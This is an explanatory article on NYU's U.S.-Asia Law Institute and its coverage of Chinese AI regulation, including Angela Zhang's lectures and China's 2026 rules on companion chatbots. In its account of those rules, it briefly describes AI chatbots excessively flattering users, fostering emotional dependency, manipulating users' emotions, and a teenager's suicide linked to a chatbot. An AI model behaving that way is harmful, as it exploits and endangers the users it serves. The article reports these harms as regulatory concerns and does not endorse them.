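# The NYU U.S.-Asia Law Institute and its work on Chinese AI regulation

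## The institute, its founder and the Chinese rules it follows

The U.S.-Asia Law Institute (USALI) is a research and exchange centre at New York University School of Law. Its staff and visiting scholars study law in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Japan and Korea, and international law relevant to the region. Jerome A. Cohen, a pioneer of the study of Chinese law in the United States, founded it with Frank Upham, a scholar of property law and of law in Japan and China. USALI's *Mission Statement* for its essay series and an obituary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *Legal Scholar Who Helped Bridge U.S.-China Divide Dies at 95* (2025), both give the founding year as 2006.

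China has written some of the world's earliest binding rules on artificial intelligence, and USALI has followed them through public lectures, short essays and a weekly news digest. AI is a small part of the institute's work. Most of its people are lawyers who have spent their careers on courts, criminal procedure, human rights and treaties, and they approach AI from that background.

On its *Mission* page, USALI describes itself as a bridge between Asia and the United States that promotes the rule of law and human rights. Its goals include "helping China and other countries improve their legal systems", but it also promises to be, where appropriate, "honest, fair, and well-informed critics" of those systems. The two roles can conflict, since a centre that trains Chinese judges and police needs Beijing's tolerance, and public criticism can exhaust it. The institute's wording has changed slightly.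 In May 2024 its home page referred to "constructive engagement with our partners to advocate for legal reform". By autumn 2026 the sentence no longer mentioned partners, and "reform" had become "progress".

Grants and gifts fund the institute's work. The largest gift on public record came from the government of Japan, which gave $5 million to the endowment in November 2017. According to NYU Law's *The Gift of Dialogue* (2018), the money was to secure the institute's future and support the use of international law in settling Asian disputes. The gift is relevant to judging USALI's work on China, though its stated purpose is unrelated to technology.

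Cohen was the founding faculty director, and Upham served as co-director until 2016. José E. Alvarez, a professor of international law and former president of the American Society of International Law, is now faculty director. Two executive directors have managed the institute day to day, and USALI's *People* page describes their careers. Ira Belkin, a former federal prosecutor, served from September 2012 to July 2019. Katherine Wilhelm, a lawyer who had earlier reported from Beijing, Hong Kong and Hanoi for the Associated Press, succeeded him in August 2019. Both had run legal grants for the Ford Foundation in Beijing and worked for Yale Law School's China Law Center.

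### Cohen's work and the exchanges that grew from it

Cohen took up Chinese law in 1960 on a Rockefeller Foundation grant, against conventional wisdom. China was then closed to most other countries and its law was an obscure specialty, according to NYU Law's *US-Asia Law Institute convenes East Asian law experts* (2020). Americans could not enter the mainland, so he went to Hong Kong and asked refugees how Chinese criminal procedure worked in practice. He based *The Criminal Process in the People's Republic of China, 1949–63* (1968) on those interviews. He joined Harvard in 1964 and founded its East Asian Legal Studies program, then lived in Beijing from 1979 to 1981, advising on trade and investment negotiations. NYU Law's *In Memoriam* (2025) dates his arrival at NYU to 1990. He practiced at the law firm Paul, Weiss for more than twenty years, according to the website *Jerome A. Cohen*.

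Cohen also worked to get people out of prison. The magazine profile NYU Law's *China's Legal Lion* (2009) credits him with helping to free Annette Lu, later vice president of Taiwan, and Kim Dae-jung, later president of South Korea. The institute took in the blind Chinese activist Chen Guangcheng, who had escaped from illegal house arrest and sheltered in the US embassy. Chen landed at Newark in May 2012 to start a fellowship at the institute, and a year later he was in open dispute with the university, an episode covered in China Law & Policy's *Posts tagged* archive on Cohen. Harvard Law School's *In Memoriam* (2025) calls Cohen both an advocate for Chinese dissidents and a proponent of continued engagement with Beijing, and the institute's mission page seems to reflect both positions.

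Much of the engagement was with individual lawyers. In the New University in Exile Consortium's *In Memoriam* (2025), the human rights lawyer Teng Biao recalled inviting about fifteen Chinese lawyers to dinner with Cohen in Beijing in the summer of 2006, the year the institute was founded. The work later became more organised. USC's *Exchange Database*, a register of US-China exchanges, lists a 2013 project in which the Ford Foundation paid for technical help to Chinese reformers working on the rights of people caught up in the criminal justice system.

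The best-documented exchange concerned wrongful convictions. In May 2015 USALI brought Barry Scheck, co-founder of the New York-based Innocence Project, and Bingcheng Lo, co-founder of its Taiwanese counterpart, to Beijing to talk with legal scholars and law enforcement officials about why innocent people confess. The staff had planned two years of activity, but the programme grew into a yearly workshop in New York. The first workshop began in October 2016 and lasted a month. At the workshops, judges, prosecutors, police officials and academics from East Asia and Vietnam visited the city's DNA laboratory and heard from people whom courts had cleared after years in prison. About 75 people had attended by 2019, according to USALI's brochure *Preventing & Redressing Wrongful Convictions*.

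The brochure also includes an example of the institute's influence. In 2018, a Chinese professor who taught the Reid Technique, an aggressive method of pressing suspects to confess, heard two visiting experts and then told the staff he wanted to learn about PEACE, a method built on open-ended questions. This is the institute's own account, based on what participants said rather than on any measured change in Chinese policing. The limits were also clear from the start. Two months after the first Beijing event, Chinese police searched the offices of Xiyuanwang, a volunteer group that takes on wrongful conviction cases.

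Cohen retired from teaching in 2020. His last book, the memoir *Eastward, Westward: A Life in Law*, came out in 2025. He died at home in New York later that year, on 22 September, aged 95. The law school held a memorial service on 23 March 2026.

USALI still works on criminal justice, partly through an English-language archive of Chinese wrongful convictions, to which the staff added two murder cases in the summer of 2026. International law now gets more attention. USALI's *Program on International Law and Relations in Asia* runs conferences, guest talks and a one-semester colloquium for NYU students, and has studied 19 settled maritime disputes for lessons that governments could use. USALI also has a Japan Center and hosts a small group of visiting scholars each year. Its list of *2026-2027 Visiting Scholars* has eight names. None of the eight works on China's AI rules, but two are judges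 interested in AI: Jen-Sheng Kuo of Taiwan, who studies its use and regulation in American court administration, and Jongwoong Park of South Korea, who is studying AI-based online dispute resolution.

### Three channels, and whose views they carry

The institute reaches the public through events, the essay series USALI Perspectives and the digest This Week in Asian Law. They differ in who is speaking, so the meaning of a quotation "from USALI" can depend on which one it came from.

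Most of the institute's events are talks by outside scholars, held in person and often also on Zoom. A member of the institute moderates, and a recording is often posted later. Some events are held with partners. For example, Columbia Business School listed a March 2026 talk on Chinese environmental policy by Alex Wang, a law professor at UCLA, that USALI co-sponsored and Wilhelm moderated. The opinions guests express are their own, including those of Angela Zhang, the law professor whose two lectures are the institute's most direct treatment of Chinese AI regulation.

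USALI Perspectives publishes essays of about 1,000 words for readers with no specialist background, and anyone may propose one. According to USALI's *How to Submit to USALI Perspectives*, essays should cover current topics that show law in action and use links instead of footnotes. A member of the editorial board reads each submission and may suggest changes. The editors welcome contentious positions and may invite a reply. USALI's *Editorial Advisory Board* page lists twelve people, including Zhang and Wilhelm. The series carries a standing notice that the essays do not represent the views of USALI or NYU, with no exception for staff such as Wilhelm, who edits the series and also writes for it.

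USALI's *This Week in Asian Law* is a weekly round-up of legal news from mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, with a paragraph of highlights followed by a section for each place. The summaries have no bylines, so the choice of items and the wording can be attributed to the institute, unlike the content of a guest's lecture. The tone is mostly that of a wire service, but occasionally the word choice reflects the institute's commitments. For example, an August 2026 summary reports that a Hong Kong court convicted two activists of incitement to subversion for "peacefully" calling for an end to one-party rule.

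USALI's home pages from 2026 give a fair idea of how it divides its attention. The versions from September, mid-October and mid-November listed fourteen different items, not counting the digest and a call for visiting scholars. Five were about mainland China: the wrongful convictions archive, a workshop on how Beijing uses law in foreign affairs, an essay on resisting foreign jurisdiction, a talk on land rights and another on the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Three were about Japan, two about Taiwan and one about aid to North Korea. The other three were about international law or corporate nationality in general.

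AI came up once on those three pages, in a digest summary about Chinese export restrictions. USALI's running list of news and events, *New and Notable*, has no 2026 event about AI, though it has several on tariffs and trade. Home pages mostly show the newest items, so this sample covers only one season and is a poor guide to the archive. In May 2024 the home page advertised a talk by Zhang that covered generative AI. The digest follows the news and is the steadier source at present. Of its twenty weekly summaries from 5 July to 21 November 2026, four had a China headline about AI.

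### How Chinese AI rules rank

The legal force of a Chinese rule depends on which body issued it, though headlines tend to attribute rules simply to "China". The National People's Congress, the national legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. Below these are administrative regulations, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issues. Next are departmental rules, which ministries and agencies write, usually under titles such as "measures" or "provisions". A lower text may not contradict a higher one. In suits against the government, judges must apply laws and State Council regulations but need only take departmental rules into account. An agency acting on its own authority can attach little more than warnings and limited fines to its rules, and heavier penalties must be based on a law.

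China regulates AI at every level of its legal hierarchy. The Cybersecurity Law has the full status of a law, and the Standing Committee amended it in October 2025 to add provisions on AI, effective 1 January 2026. AI Law Wiki's *Asia Pacific AI Law Developments 2026* describes this as the first time a major national law in China has included AI governance. The State Council's Regulation on Network Data Security Management ranks below the law and requires providers of generative AI services to protect their training data. The rules that Western readers hear most about, such as the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI (some translators write "Provisional Measures"), are lower still, as departmental rules. For penalties, the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes.

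The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) leads in writing and enforcing these rules, often jointly with the ministries responsible for industry, policing or broadcasting. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator. The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one against AI misuse, which ended in June 2025, the authorities removed more than 3,500 AI products and over 960,000 pieces of content, according to an overview by the law firm HSF Kramer.

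The main AI rules came out in the following order. The issue dates and requirements for the first four, and the details of the December 2025 draft, come from HSF Kramer. The months in which the first three took effect come from AI Law Wiki.

| Subject | Issued | In force | Main demands on providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 | Take responsibility for the algorithm's security; publish the rules by which it recommends content |
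| Deep synthesis (deepfakes and similar media) | November 2022 | January 2023 | Set up algorithm and ethics reviews; keep technical safeguards |
| Generative AI services offered to the public (the Interim Measures) | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | Keep information secure; prevent discrimination |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | March 2025 | 1 September 2025 | Put visible labels on content that could mislead, and hidden ones in file metadata |
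| Human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots | Draft December 2025, final rules 2026 | 2026 | In the draft: secure user data, limit emotional dependency, protect minors |

Agencies wrote all five, and each covers one type of service or output. Despite their title, the labelling measures are a "normative document", one step below a departmental rule, because the CAC and its partner agencies issued them by notice rather than by ministerial order. China still has no general AI law, though academics and members of the legislature have proposed one. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public therefore has to read several of these texts together, along with the higher-ranking cybersecurity and data laws and many technical standards that detail how to comply in practice.

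## Angela Zhang's lectures on how China regulates AI

In both of her talks at USALI, Angela Zhang argued that China's AI rules look strict but leave most of the industry a good deal of freedom, because the government wants its AI companies to grow.

The first talk, "The Paradox of Chinese AI Regulation: Too Little and Too Much?", took place on 11 October 2023. USALI co-sponsored it with the Guarini Institute for Global Legal Studies, another NYU centre, and the APEC Study Center at Columbia University, according to NYU School of Law's *The Paradox of Chinese AI Regulation* (2023). Benedict Kingsbury, Guarini's faculty director, moderated. Zhang was then a global professor of law at NYU and a professor at the University of Hong Kong.

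Zhang returned on 15 April 2024 to discuss her new book, *High Wire: How China Regulates Big Tech and Governs Its Economy*. The event page, the US-Asia Law Institute's *High Wire* (2024), again lists Guarini and Columbia as partners and advertises a look ahead at China's strategy for generative AI.

Both event pages have an abstract but no transcript, so this reconstruction of the argument relies on what Zhang wrote and said in the same period, and may differ from the lectures in detail. The main source is her paper *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, in which she thanks workshop participants at NYU and Columbia for comments on an earlier draft. She also explained the book in Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024), an interview for the website Tech Policy Press.

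### Strict on information, lenient on industry

Zhang begins with the Chinese government's conflicting interests in AI. AI can help citizens organise and can influence what they read, which worries a party that wants to control public debate. It also improves surveillance and drives economic growth, on which the party's legitimacy partly depends. Zhang says the government therefore takes a "bifurcated" approach, controlling information tightly but treating industry favourably in most other respects.

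The strict side of China's AI regulation predates chatbots. In April 2018 Toutiao, a news app owned by ByteDance, was temporarily removed from Chinese app stores for circulating content that the authorities considered inappropriate. ByteDance blamed its algorithm, which recommended content by popularity and user preference. The authorities told the company to add human oversight and bring its content into line with socialist values. That year the CAC also began to require security assessments from online services that could mobilise public opinion, and it later extended the requirement to recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Zhang regards the assessment as effectively a licence. She wrote in 2024 that no other country required one before a company could launch a generative AI service.

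Her explanation for the lenient half is that the state has several roles in the AI business at once:

- As policymaker, the central government launched at least ten AI initiatives between 2015 and 2018.
- As investor, it puts money into AI companies through "guidance funds", which combine public and private capital.
- As supplier, it gave facial recognition companies large amounts of government data on which to train their systems.
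- As customer, it was the biggest client of those same companies.
- As regulator, it writes and enforces the rules for all of them.

Zhang argues that a government this deeply involved has no strong commitment to strict regulation. The supplier and customer examples both come from facial recognition, so it is less certain that they apply to consumer chatbots. But she also points to factors that affect the whole industry. American chip export limits had made AI a matter of national rivalry, and harms such as job loss and discrimination had not yet threatened political stability.

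The government had also recently learned how much damage harsh regulation could do. On 2 November 2020 four financial regulators published draft rules on online lending. The next day the authorities halted the share offering of Ant Group, the world's largest financial technology company. On Christmas Eve the competition regulator posted a one-sentence notice that it was investigating Alibaba, the online retailer that, like Ant, was part of Jack Ma's business empire. Alibaba's shares fell more than 13% on the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion. When the regulator fined the company $2.8 billion four months later, Zhang told Hendrix, the shares rose 7% because investors were relieved that the investigation was over.

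The campaign spread to ride-hailing, tutoring and other businesses, and by 2022 it had wiped more than $1 trillion from the value of China's large technology companies. Zhang thinks the regulators were addressing real problems, including the financial risk Ant posed, but handled them badly. Investors and entrepreneurs retreated. The economy slumped in 2023, and youth unemployment passed 20% that June. In her view, officials concluded that they could not risk frightening investors again just as generative AI was taking off. She infers this mainly from the timing and content of the rules that followed.

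### The dynamic pyramid model

*High Wire* explains these swings with a general theory that Zhang calls the dynamic pyramid model. The pyramid's four layers are top leaders, regulators, companies and the public. In her account, the system has three properties: hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Hierarchy means that regulators answer to the leaders above them and look to them for signals. While the leaders favour an industry, or their wishes are unclear, regulators do very little. Once the leaders turn against it, regulators compete to show loyalty and do too much. The title of the 2023 lecture seems to refer to this pattern. Volatility is the resulting cycle of neglect, crackdown and retreat. Fragility means that even well-meant campaigns have poor results. News of the damage passes up through the layers of government and arrives late or distorted, so by the time leaders react, the side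 effects are severe and the correction is abrupt. Zhang sees the same sequence in China's handling of Covid-19, when the government kept strict controls for a long time and then lifted them almost overnight.

For AI, the model predicts a long period of weak regulation. Zhang told Hendrix that she expected the rules to stay very lax "until something really bad happened". Her paper explains that this is dangerous because the risks of advanced AI are uncertain, so leaders may recognise a serious harm only when it is too late to reverse. She therefore recommends more international dialogue with China on AI safety, even though she thinks China's lenient rules may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones.

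The prediction has no date, and Zhang does not say how bad the event must be. Both years of leniency and a sudden crackdown would fit the model, but steady, moderate tightening without a disaster would count against it. The model may also be less specific to China than it appears. Zhang applies it to American policy on TikTok, where presidents also have wide discretion and courts have limited oversight. This suggests that concentrated power with weak judicial review explains much of the pattern, whatever the political system.

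### How the generative AI rules changed in 2023

Zhang's main evidence for the lenient half is the redrafting of the Interim Measures. The CAC published a draft on 11 April 2023 and the final text on 13 July. The table shows the duties that became lighter. Most of the comparison is Zhang's, but the change on real names comes from Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures*.

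| Subject | April 2023 draft | Final Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Providers must ensure that generated content is true and accurate (Art. 4) | Providers must take appropriate measures and exercise due diligence (Art. 4) |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that data is true, accurate and objective (Art. 7) | The same duty of diligence replaces the guarantee (Art. 7) |
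| Illegal output | Providers must retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur (Art. 15) | No three-month deadline |
| User profiling | Prohibited | No ban; providers may not unlawfully keep input that could identify a user, or unlawfully share input (Art. 11) |
| Real names | Providers must verify users' identities | No such requirement |
| Misuse by users | Providers must suspend or end service, even for breaches of commercial or social ethics (Art. 19) | Covers illegal activity only; providers may give a warning or limit functions instead (Art. 14) |

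The first two changes matter most. Language models sometimes produce false statements, and no developer knows how to prevent this entirely. The draft would have put a provider in breach whenever its chatbot produced one. The final text instead requires the provider to take reasonable care, which a company can plan for.

The final measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. Only services that could influence public opinion need the security assessment. A new clause attaches "equal importance to development and security", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023) noted.

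Zhang interprets these changes using the work of Richard McAdams, an American legal theorist who argues that law affects behaviour by conveying information and coordinating people, as well as by threatening punishment. The CAC wrote the draft alone, but six other bodies co-signed the final version, including the ministries for science and industry and the state planning agency, all of which promote AI. Zhang argues that the final text gave investors a credible sign that supporters of growth had won an argument inside the government, and also signalled to regulators and courts that they should be lenient. She concedes that the measures are only interim, which weakens the signal over the long term.

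Some of the relief was smaller than it appears in the table. The 2022 rules on deepfakes, which cover most generative AI, still required users to register with their real names. Providers still had to uphold "core socialist values", and a few months later the CAC's standards committee, TC260, issued detailed instructions for testing training data and output for illegal content. These demands are mostly about controlling information, so they fit Zhang's account, but they also show that comparing two legal texts is a poor way to measure a company's total workload.

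### Sheehan's view and Zhang's reply

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, puts more weight on the rules themselves. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) described them as among the first binding national regulations on AI anywhere, and said their specific requirements would change how companies build AI in China and abroad. He was arguing mainly against Western commentators who dismissed the rules as ones the party could ignore.

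Several of Sheehan's examples are unrelated to censorship. The 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms protect workers whose schedules are set by algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations. Companies must also file details of certain algorithms in a government registry, and some had to make more than five filings for a single app. Sheehan thought officials were learning about the technology even from clumsy procedures like these, and that this was preparing them to write a general AI law.

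His paper came out on 10 July 2023, three days before the CAC published the final Interim Measures, so it assessed the much harsher draft. Carnegie later added a note that the final version was "significantly less restrictive". The softer final rules weakened one of his three main examples, though the 2021 and 2022 rules were already in force.

Zhang replies to him by name in the University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang*, a short summary of her argument. She accepts that China acted early but objects that the picture of China as a leader in regulating AI leaves out the government's stake in the industry. In her paper she adds that the Interim Measures offer the Chinese public little protection, since they largely repeat existing law and avoid the hard questions. For example, they forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when they process training data, but do not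 define infringement.

Zhang and Sheehan agree on more than this exchange suggests. Like Zhang, Sheehan names information control as the government's overriding goal and global leadership in AI as another. They disagree about whether companies' other duties, such as protecting workers and consumers, constrain them in practice. Later work from Carnegie partly supports each of them. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) observe that the 2023 measures included a vague call to combat AI addiction that was not enforced afterwards, as Zhang would expect. But they also judge that Chinese AI companies face perhaps the heaviest compliance burden in the world, though the trend over three years had been to streamline it. Zhang seems right about the direction of policy, and Sheehan seems right about how much regulation remains.

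### A test: the 2026 rules on human-like AI

Newer rules provide a test of Zhang's thesis on a case she had not seen. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules for AI that imitates human personality and interacts with users emotionally. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July.

Officials worried about dependency on AI companions, especially among young people. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, in which more than one in five said they wanted to talk only with AI.

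The redrafting partly repeated the pattern of 2023. Singer and Sheehan had warned in February that the draft's definition could cover nearly every public chatbot, but doubted the CAC would go that far. The final measures apply only to services that offer ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. The draft also required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on conversations. Singer and Sheehan called this requirement a major blow to companies and expected the CAC to soften or remove it. The final consent rule covers only sensitive personal information.

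The rules for children, by contrast, became stricter. Under the draft, a minor could use an emotional companionship service with a guardian's permission. The final measures forbid companies to offer virtual partners or family members to anyone under 18, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service.

The list of prohibited conduct begins with the usual political content, such as incitement to subversion, and then covers much that is new. As Latham & Watkins set out, providers may not:

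- generate content that encourages or glorifies suicide or self-harm;
- flatter users excessively or make them emotionally dependent, at the expense of their real relationships;
- manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions against their own interests.

Providers must also remind users every two hours how long they have been talking, and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user's life seems to be in danger. They must complete a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. App stores must check that the assessment exists.

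Zhang's account explains the narrower scope and the weaker consent rule well. Both changes protect the general-purpose chatbots that matter most to China's competition with the United States, and the planning agency and the industry ministry again signed the final text. Her account explains the rest of the rules less well. The government imposed detailed duties on emotional dependency and made one of them stricter during drafting, even though emotional dependency is neither a question of information control nor an immediate threat to political stability.

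No disaster in China came first, either. Singer and Sheehan found no highly publicised case there comparable to the American ones, though Chinese policy circles often cited the lawsuit over a Florida teenager's suicide after conversations with a Character.ai chatbot. Zhang could answer that the disaster happened abroad, or that companion apps are too minor an industry for the state to protect. A simpler explanation is that the government has long restricted children's use of video games and phones, and has now extended that policy to AI. If so, the division into strict information control and lenient industry rules leaves out child protection.

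The largest companies reacted before the measures took effect. Maynard reports in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Tencent removed the feature for creating custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June. In early July, ByteDance announced that its Doubao chatbot would drop a similar feature on 15 July. Alibaba set 10 July as the end date for Qwen's human-like and user-made characters and 15 July for its wider agent functions. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that users protested at losing their chat histories.

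Maynard explains that the rules were aimed at chatbots with a fixed personality, which Chinese companies call *zhinengti*, the same word they use for agents that carry out tasks on their own. Some English headlines about the companies removing "agents" therefore sounded like a retreat from task-performing AI. ByteDance also stayed in the companion business. Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Moving companions out of the main chatbot may be a way to keep it clear of the new duties.

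Zhang's pyramid model explains the speed of the response better than the fines do. The fines are too small to explain much, at 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (at most about $30,000), although regulators can also order a company to stop the service. Alibaba lost far more from a one-sentence announcement in 2020 than from the record fine that followed. Since then, Chinese technology companies have had good reason to act on government signals before any penalty arrives.

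## What the essays and weekly digest record about technology regulation

Apart from hosting Zhang's lectures, USALI has published little about China's AI rules. Its topic index for USALI Perspectives has labels for data governance, antitrust and the internet, but none for artificial intelligence. In 2024 the tags on its *Institute News* page included cybersecurity but not AI. The subject comes up most often in the weekly digest, in entries of a few sentences. The essays are more useful on the related question of how China's technology and law affect other countries.

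### The "Beijing Effect" on data rules abroad

The U.S.-Asia Law Institute published the essay *Understanding China's Growing Influence in Global Data Governance*, by Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, on 1 April 2021. Erie and Streinz argued that China would have more influence over data rules in developing countries, where Chinese companies were building the networks, than in the United States or Europe. Erie studies modern China at Oxford, and Streinz was running Guarini Global Law & Tech, a separate NYU programme, at the time.

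The usual explanation of how data rules spread is the legal scholar Anu Bradford's "Brussels Effect", in which multinational companies gravitate towards the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, and other countries then imitate it. Erie and Streinz thought China's influence worked differently, through a "Beijing Effect" that combines a push from China with a pull from the countries that buy its technology.

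Beijing's diplomatic push includes promoting "data sovereignty", meaning government control over data inside a country and across its borders, at the UN and in internet governance bodies. As part of the same push, it has joined a regional trade agreement that lets members restrict data flows when they think it necessary. The pull comes from governments that want cheap, good cables, data centres and cameras, and hope to build a digital economy without giving up control of data. China's own growth makes that hope look realistic. Some governments then also borrow from Chinese law. The essay's example is Vietnam, which drew on China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law.

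Much of the essay's evidence, though, is about resistance, and Erie and Streinz used it to show that host countries are not powerless. In February 2020 a court in São Paulo suspended plans for facial recognition cameras in the city's metro, citing a data protection law that had not yet taken effect. Huawei was a likely bidder for the contract. In March 2021 the state's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed such cameras. India banned 59 Chinese apps, citing privacy, and TikTok faced bans in Indonesia, Bangladesh and Pakistan over its content.

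The cases also weaken the theory. Brazil's data protection law resembles the GDPR, so the rule that stopped the cameras owed more to European law than to Chinese law, and a country can evidently import Chinese equipment without adopting Chinese law. The clearest legal borrowing is close to China's borders. In *China's Evolving Data Governance Regime* (2022), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the same point about Vietnam and also cited a draft cybersecurity law from Myanmar's military junta. Both governments are authoritarian and might have wanted such laws without China's example.

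In the full article, *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz went further and called data sovereignty "illusory" for the buyers, because the Chinese party-state keeps some control over the companies that supply them.

According to JURIST's *Navigating Cross-Border Data Transfers* (2024), China showed signs of easing its controls on data exports from the second half of 2023, while the United States retreated from its full support for free data flows. In spring 2024, USALI's digest reported an update to the CAC's rules on sending data abroad.

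China has moved from promoting a principle to founding organisations. Cory (2026), in testimony to the same commission, described the World Data Organization as an institutional "inflection point" and listed the fusion of AI and data governance among the trends to watch. In July 2026 USALI reported that 29 countries had signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founding members include Russia, ten African countries, twelve Asian ones and Brazil. Erie and Streinz did not discuss AI rules, but the new body continues the push they described. Brazil bought from Huawei without copying Chinese data law, and its membership does not mean it will copy Chinese AI law.

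### Digital currency and foreign jurisdiction

Sovereignty was also the theme of an event on 29 November 2022 about blockchain, cryptocurrency and central bank digital currency. The Chinese government promoted blockchain and had advanced plans for a state digital currency, but prohibited crypto mining and trading. In its announcement, the U.S.-Asia Law Institute attributed this approach to "cyber sovereignty". The announcement did not mention AI.

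More recently the institute has turned to what Beijing calls "foreign-related rule of law", its programme for using law in dealings with other countries. Chinese scholars wrote more than 2,000 articles on it in five years, but there was little work in English, so USALI and Marie Adele Carrai of NYU Shanghai held a workshop in November 2025.

A 2026 essay by Zheng (Sophia) Tang deals with one product of that programme, a State Council regulation against foreign "extraterritorial jurisdiction", which means a state applying its law to people or conduct outside its territory. When the regulation came out in April 2026, USALI's digest explained that it was meant to help China identify, block and punish foreign measures such as sanctions and export controls. The regulation would make it harder for multinationals to obey both American and Chinese law.

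According to USALI's summary of Tang's essay, the regulation requires a foreign state's claim of jurisdiction to be "justified" as well as lawful. Tang thinks this standard could influence customary international law, the unwritten rules that form when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it.

The argument may depend partly on translation. The summary of Tang's essay translates the regulation's title as "Countering Unjustified Extraterritorial Jurisdiction", but the digest translates the same Chinese word, *budang*, as "Improper". The digest also describes the targets as foreign actions "in violation of international law or norms", which is closer to an ordinary test of legality. A rule also becomes customary law only if other states accept it. In May 2026 China Law & Practice's *China Law News* (2026) reported the regulation's first use, an order barring Chinese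 entities from assisting an EU anti-subsidy investigation. Other governments could easily see that as retaliation rather than as a legal standard worth adopting. Neither the digest entry nor the summary of the essay connects the regulation to AI.

### AI rules in the weekly digest

Within days of the Interim Measures' release, USALI covered them in four sentences in its digest for 9–15 July 2023. It reported that China had become one of the first countries to regulate the technology behind ChatGPT, and that providers must conduct security reviews and register their algorithms. It also reported that the final text relaxed some punitive provisions of the draft, a change central to Zhang's argument, and would take effect on 15 August.

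The entry did not specify which provisions had changed, and it made the security review sound mandatory for every provider. It also named only the CAC, whereas *China* (2023), a short Library of Congress article on the final measures, lists the six regulators that co-signed them. Zhang's reading of the redraft relies on those signatures, so a reader of the digest would have missed the politics behind the changes.

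The entry on labelling, in the digest for 16–22 March 2025, has similar faults. USALI wrote that all AI-generated content would need clear labels from 1 September, both in a form people can see or hear and in metadata, and that AI providers and app stores must ensure compliance. But visible labels are required only on content that could mislead, according to HSF Kramer's overview. USALI also called the measures a "regulation", though they rank well below one in China's legal hierarchy, a difference that might matter to a law institute's readers.

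The labelling duties were also less new than the entry suggested. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI Generated Content*, the measures carry out duties already in the earlier rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The CAC released a mandatory national standard with the measures, which a company would need in order to comply.

USALI did not mention labelling again in the week the rules took effect. Its digest for 1–7 September 2025 opened with a court interpretation on labour disputes that came into force on the same day as the rules. The institute did cover the rules on human-like AI when they took effect. Its July 2026 entry lists the main prohibitions and a duty to have a person take over the chat when users say they mean to hurt themselves.

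That entry does not compare the final rules with the draft, so a reader could mistake the rules for a simple crackdown. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, a newsletter issue on the same measures, makes that comparison and concludes that the rules became softer overall but stricter on child protection.

USALI's July entry said the agencies had acted "following four deaths reportedly linked to such apps", but gave no place, date or source. Singer and Sheehan, writing in February 2026, had found no highly publicised case in China. If the four deaths happened there, the rules look less like an exception to Zhang's model and more like the reaction to disaster that it predicts.

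The digest also shows China loosening some rules for children online while tightening others. In April 2026 USALI reported that the CAC had replaced a blanket ban on minors tipping live-stream hosts with a guardian consent requirement for users aged eight to eighteen. The companion rules moved in the opposite direction, from requiring guardian consent to banning virtual partners. The digest for 29 March to 4 April 2026 led with a draft on "digital humans", AI-animated figures that interact with people. The draft would forbid virtual intimate relationships with minors, require prominent labels and bar the use of other people's personal data without consent.

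### Exports, courts and comparisons with neighbours

AI has become more prominent in the digest. In 2021 the China headlines on technology included Alibaba's antitrust fine and a proposal on car data security. From August to November 2024, none of sixteen weekly summaries had a China headline about AI, though two South Korean headlines concerned deepfake pornography. Four China headlines about AI appeared between July and November 2026. They covered overseas access to Chinese models, the new organisation in Shanghai, guidance for courts and limits on technology exports, and three of them were about China's dealings with other countries. Someone who read only the headlines would think Chinese AI policy was mainly about trade and diplomacy, because the rules on human-like AI were further down the page.

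Still, the export items add to Zhang's account. USALI reported that in spring 2026 the authorities barred the Chinese co-founders of Manus, an AI agent company that Meta had bought for $2 billion, from leaving the country. In July, it cited a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that the Ministry of Commerce had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and others about restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Officials had also discussed making leaks of proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. By mid-October, the government had announced plans to restrict or ban exports of forty technologies in AI, chip design and solar power.

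Zhang's division between strict control of information and lenient treatment of industry does not easily cover the state's current approach to AI companies. The state is limiting what they may sell, and to whom, to keep their technology at home, but it is also still supporting the industry. The budget that the legislature approved in March 2026 aimed to raise central spending on basic research by 16.3%, and USALI noted the special focus on AI and robotics in the spending plans.

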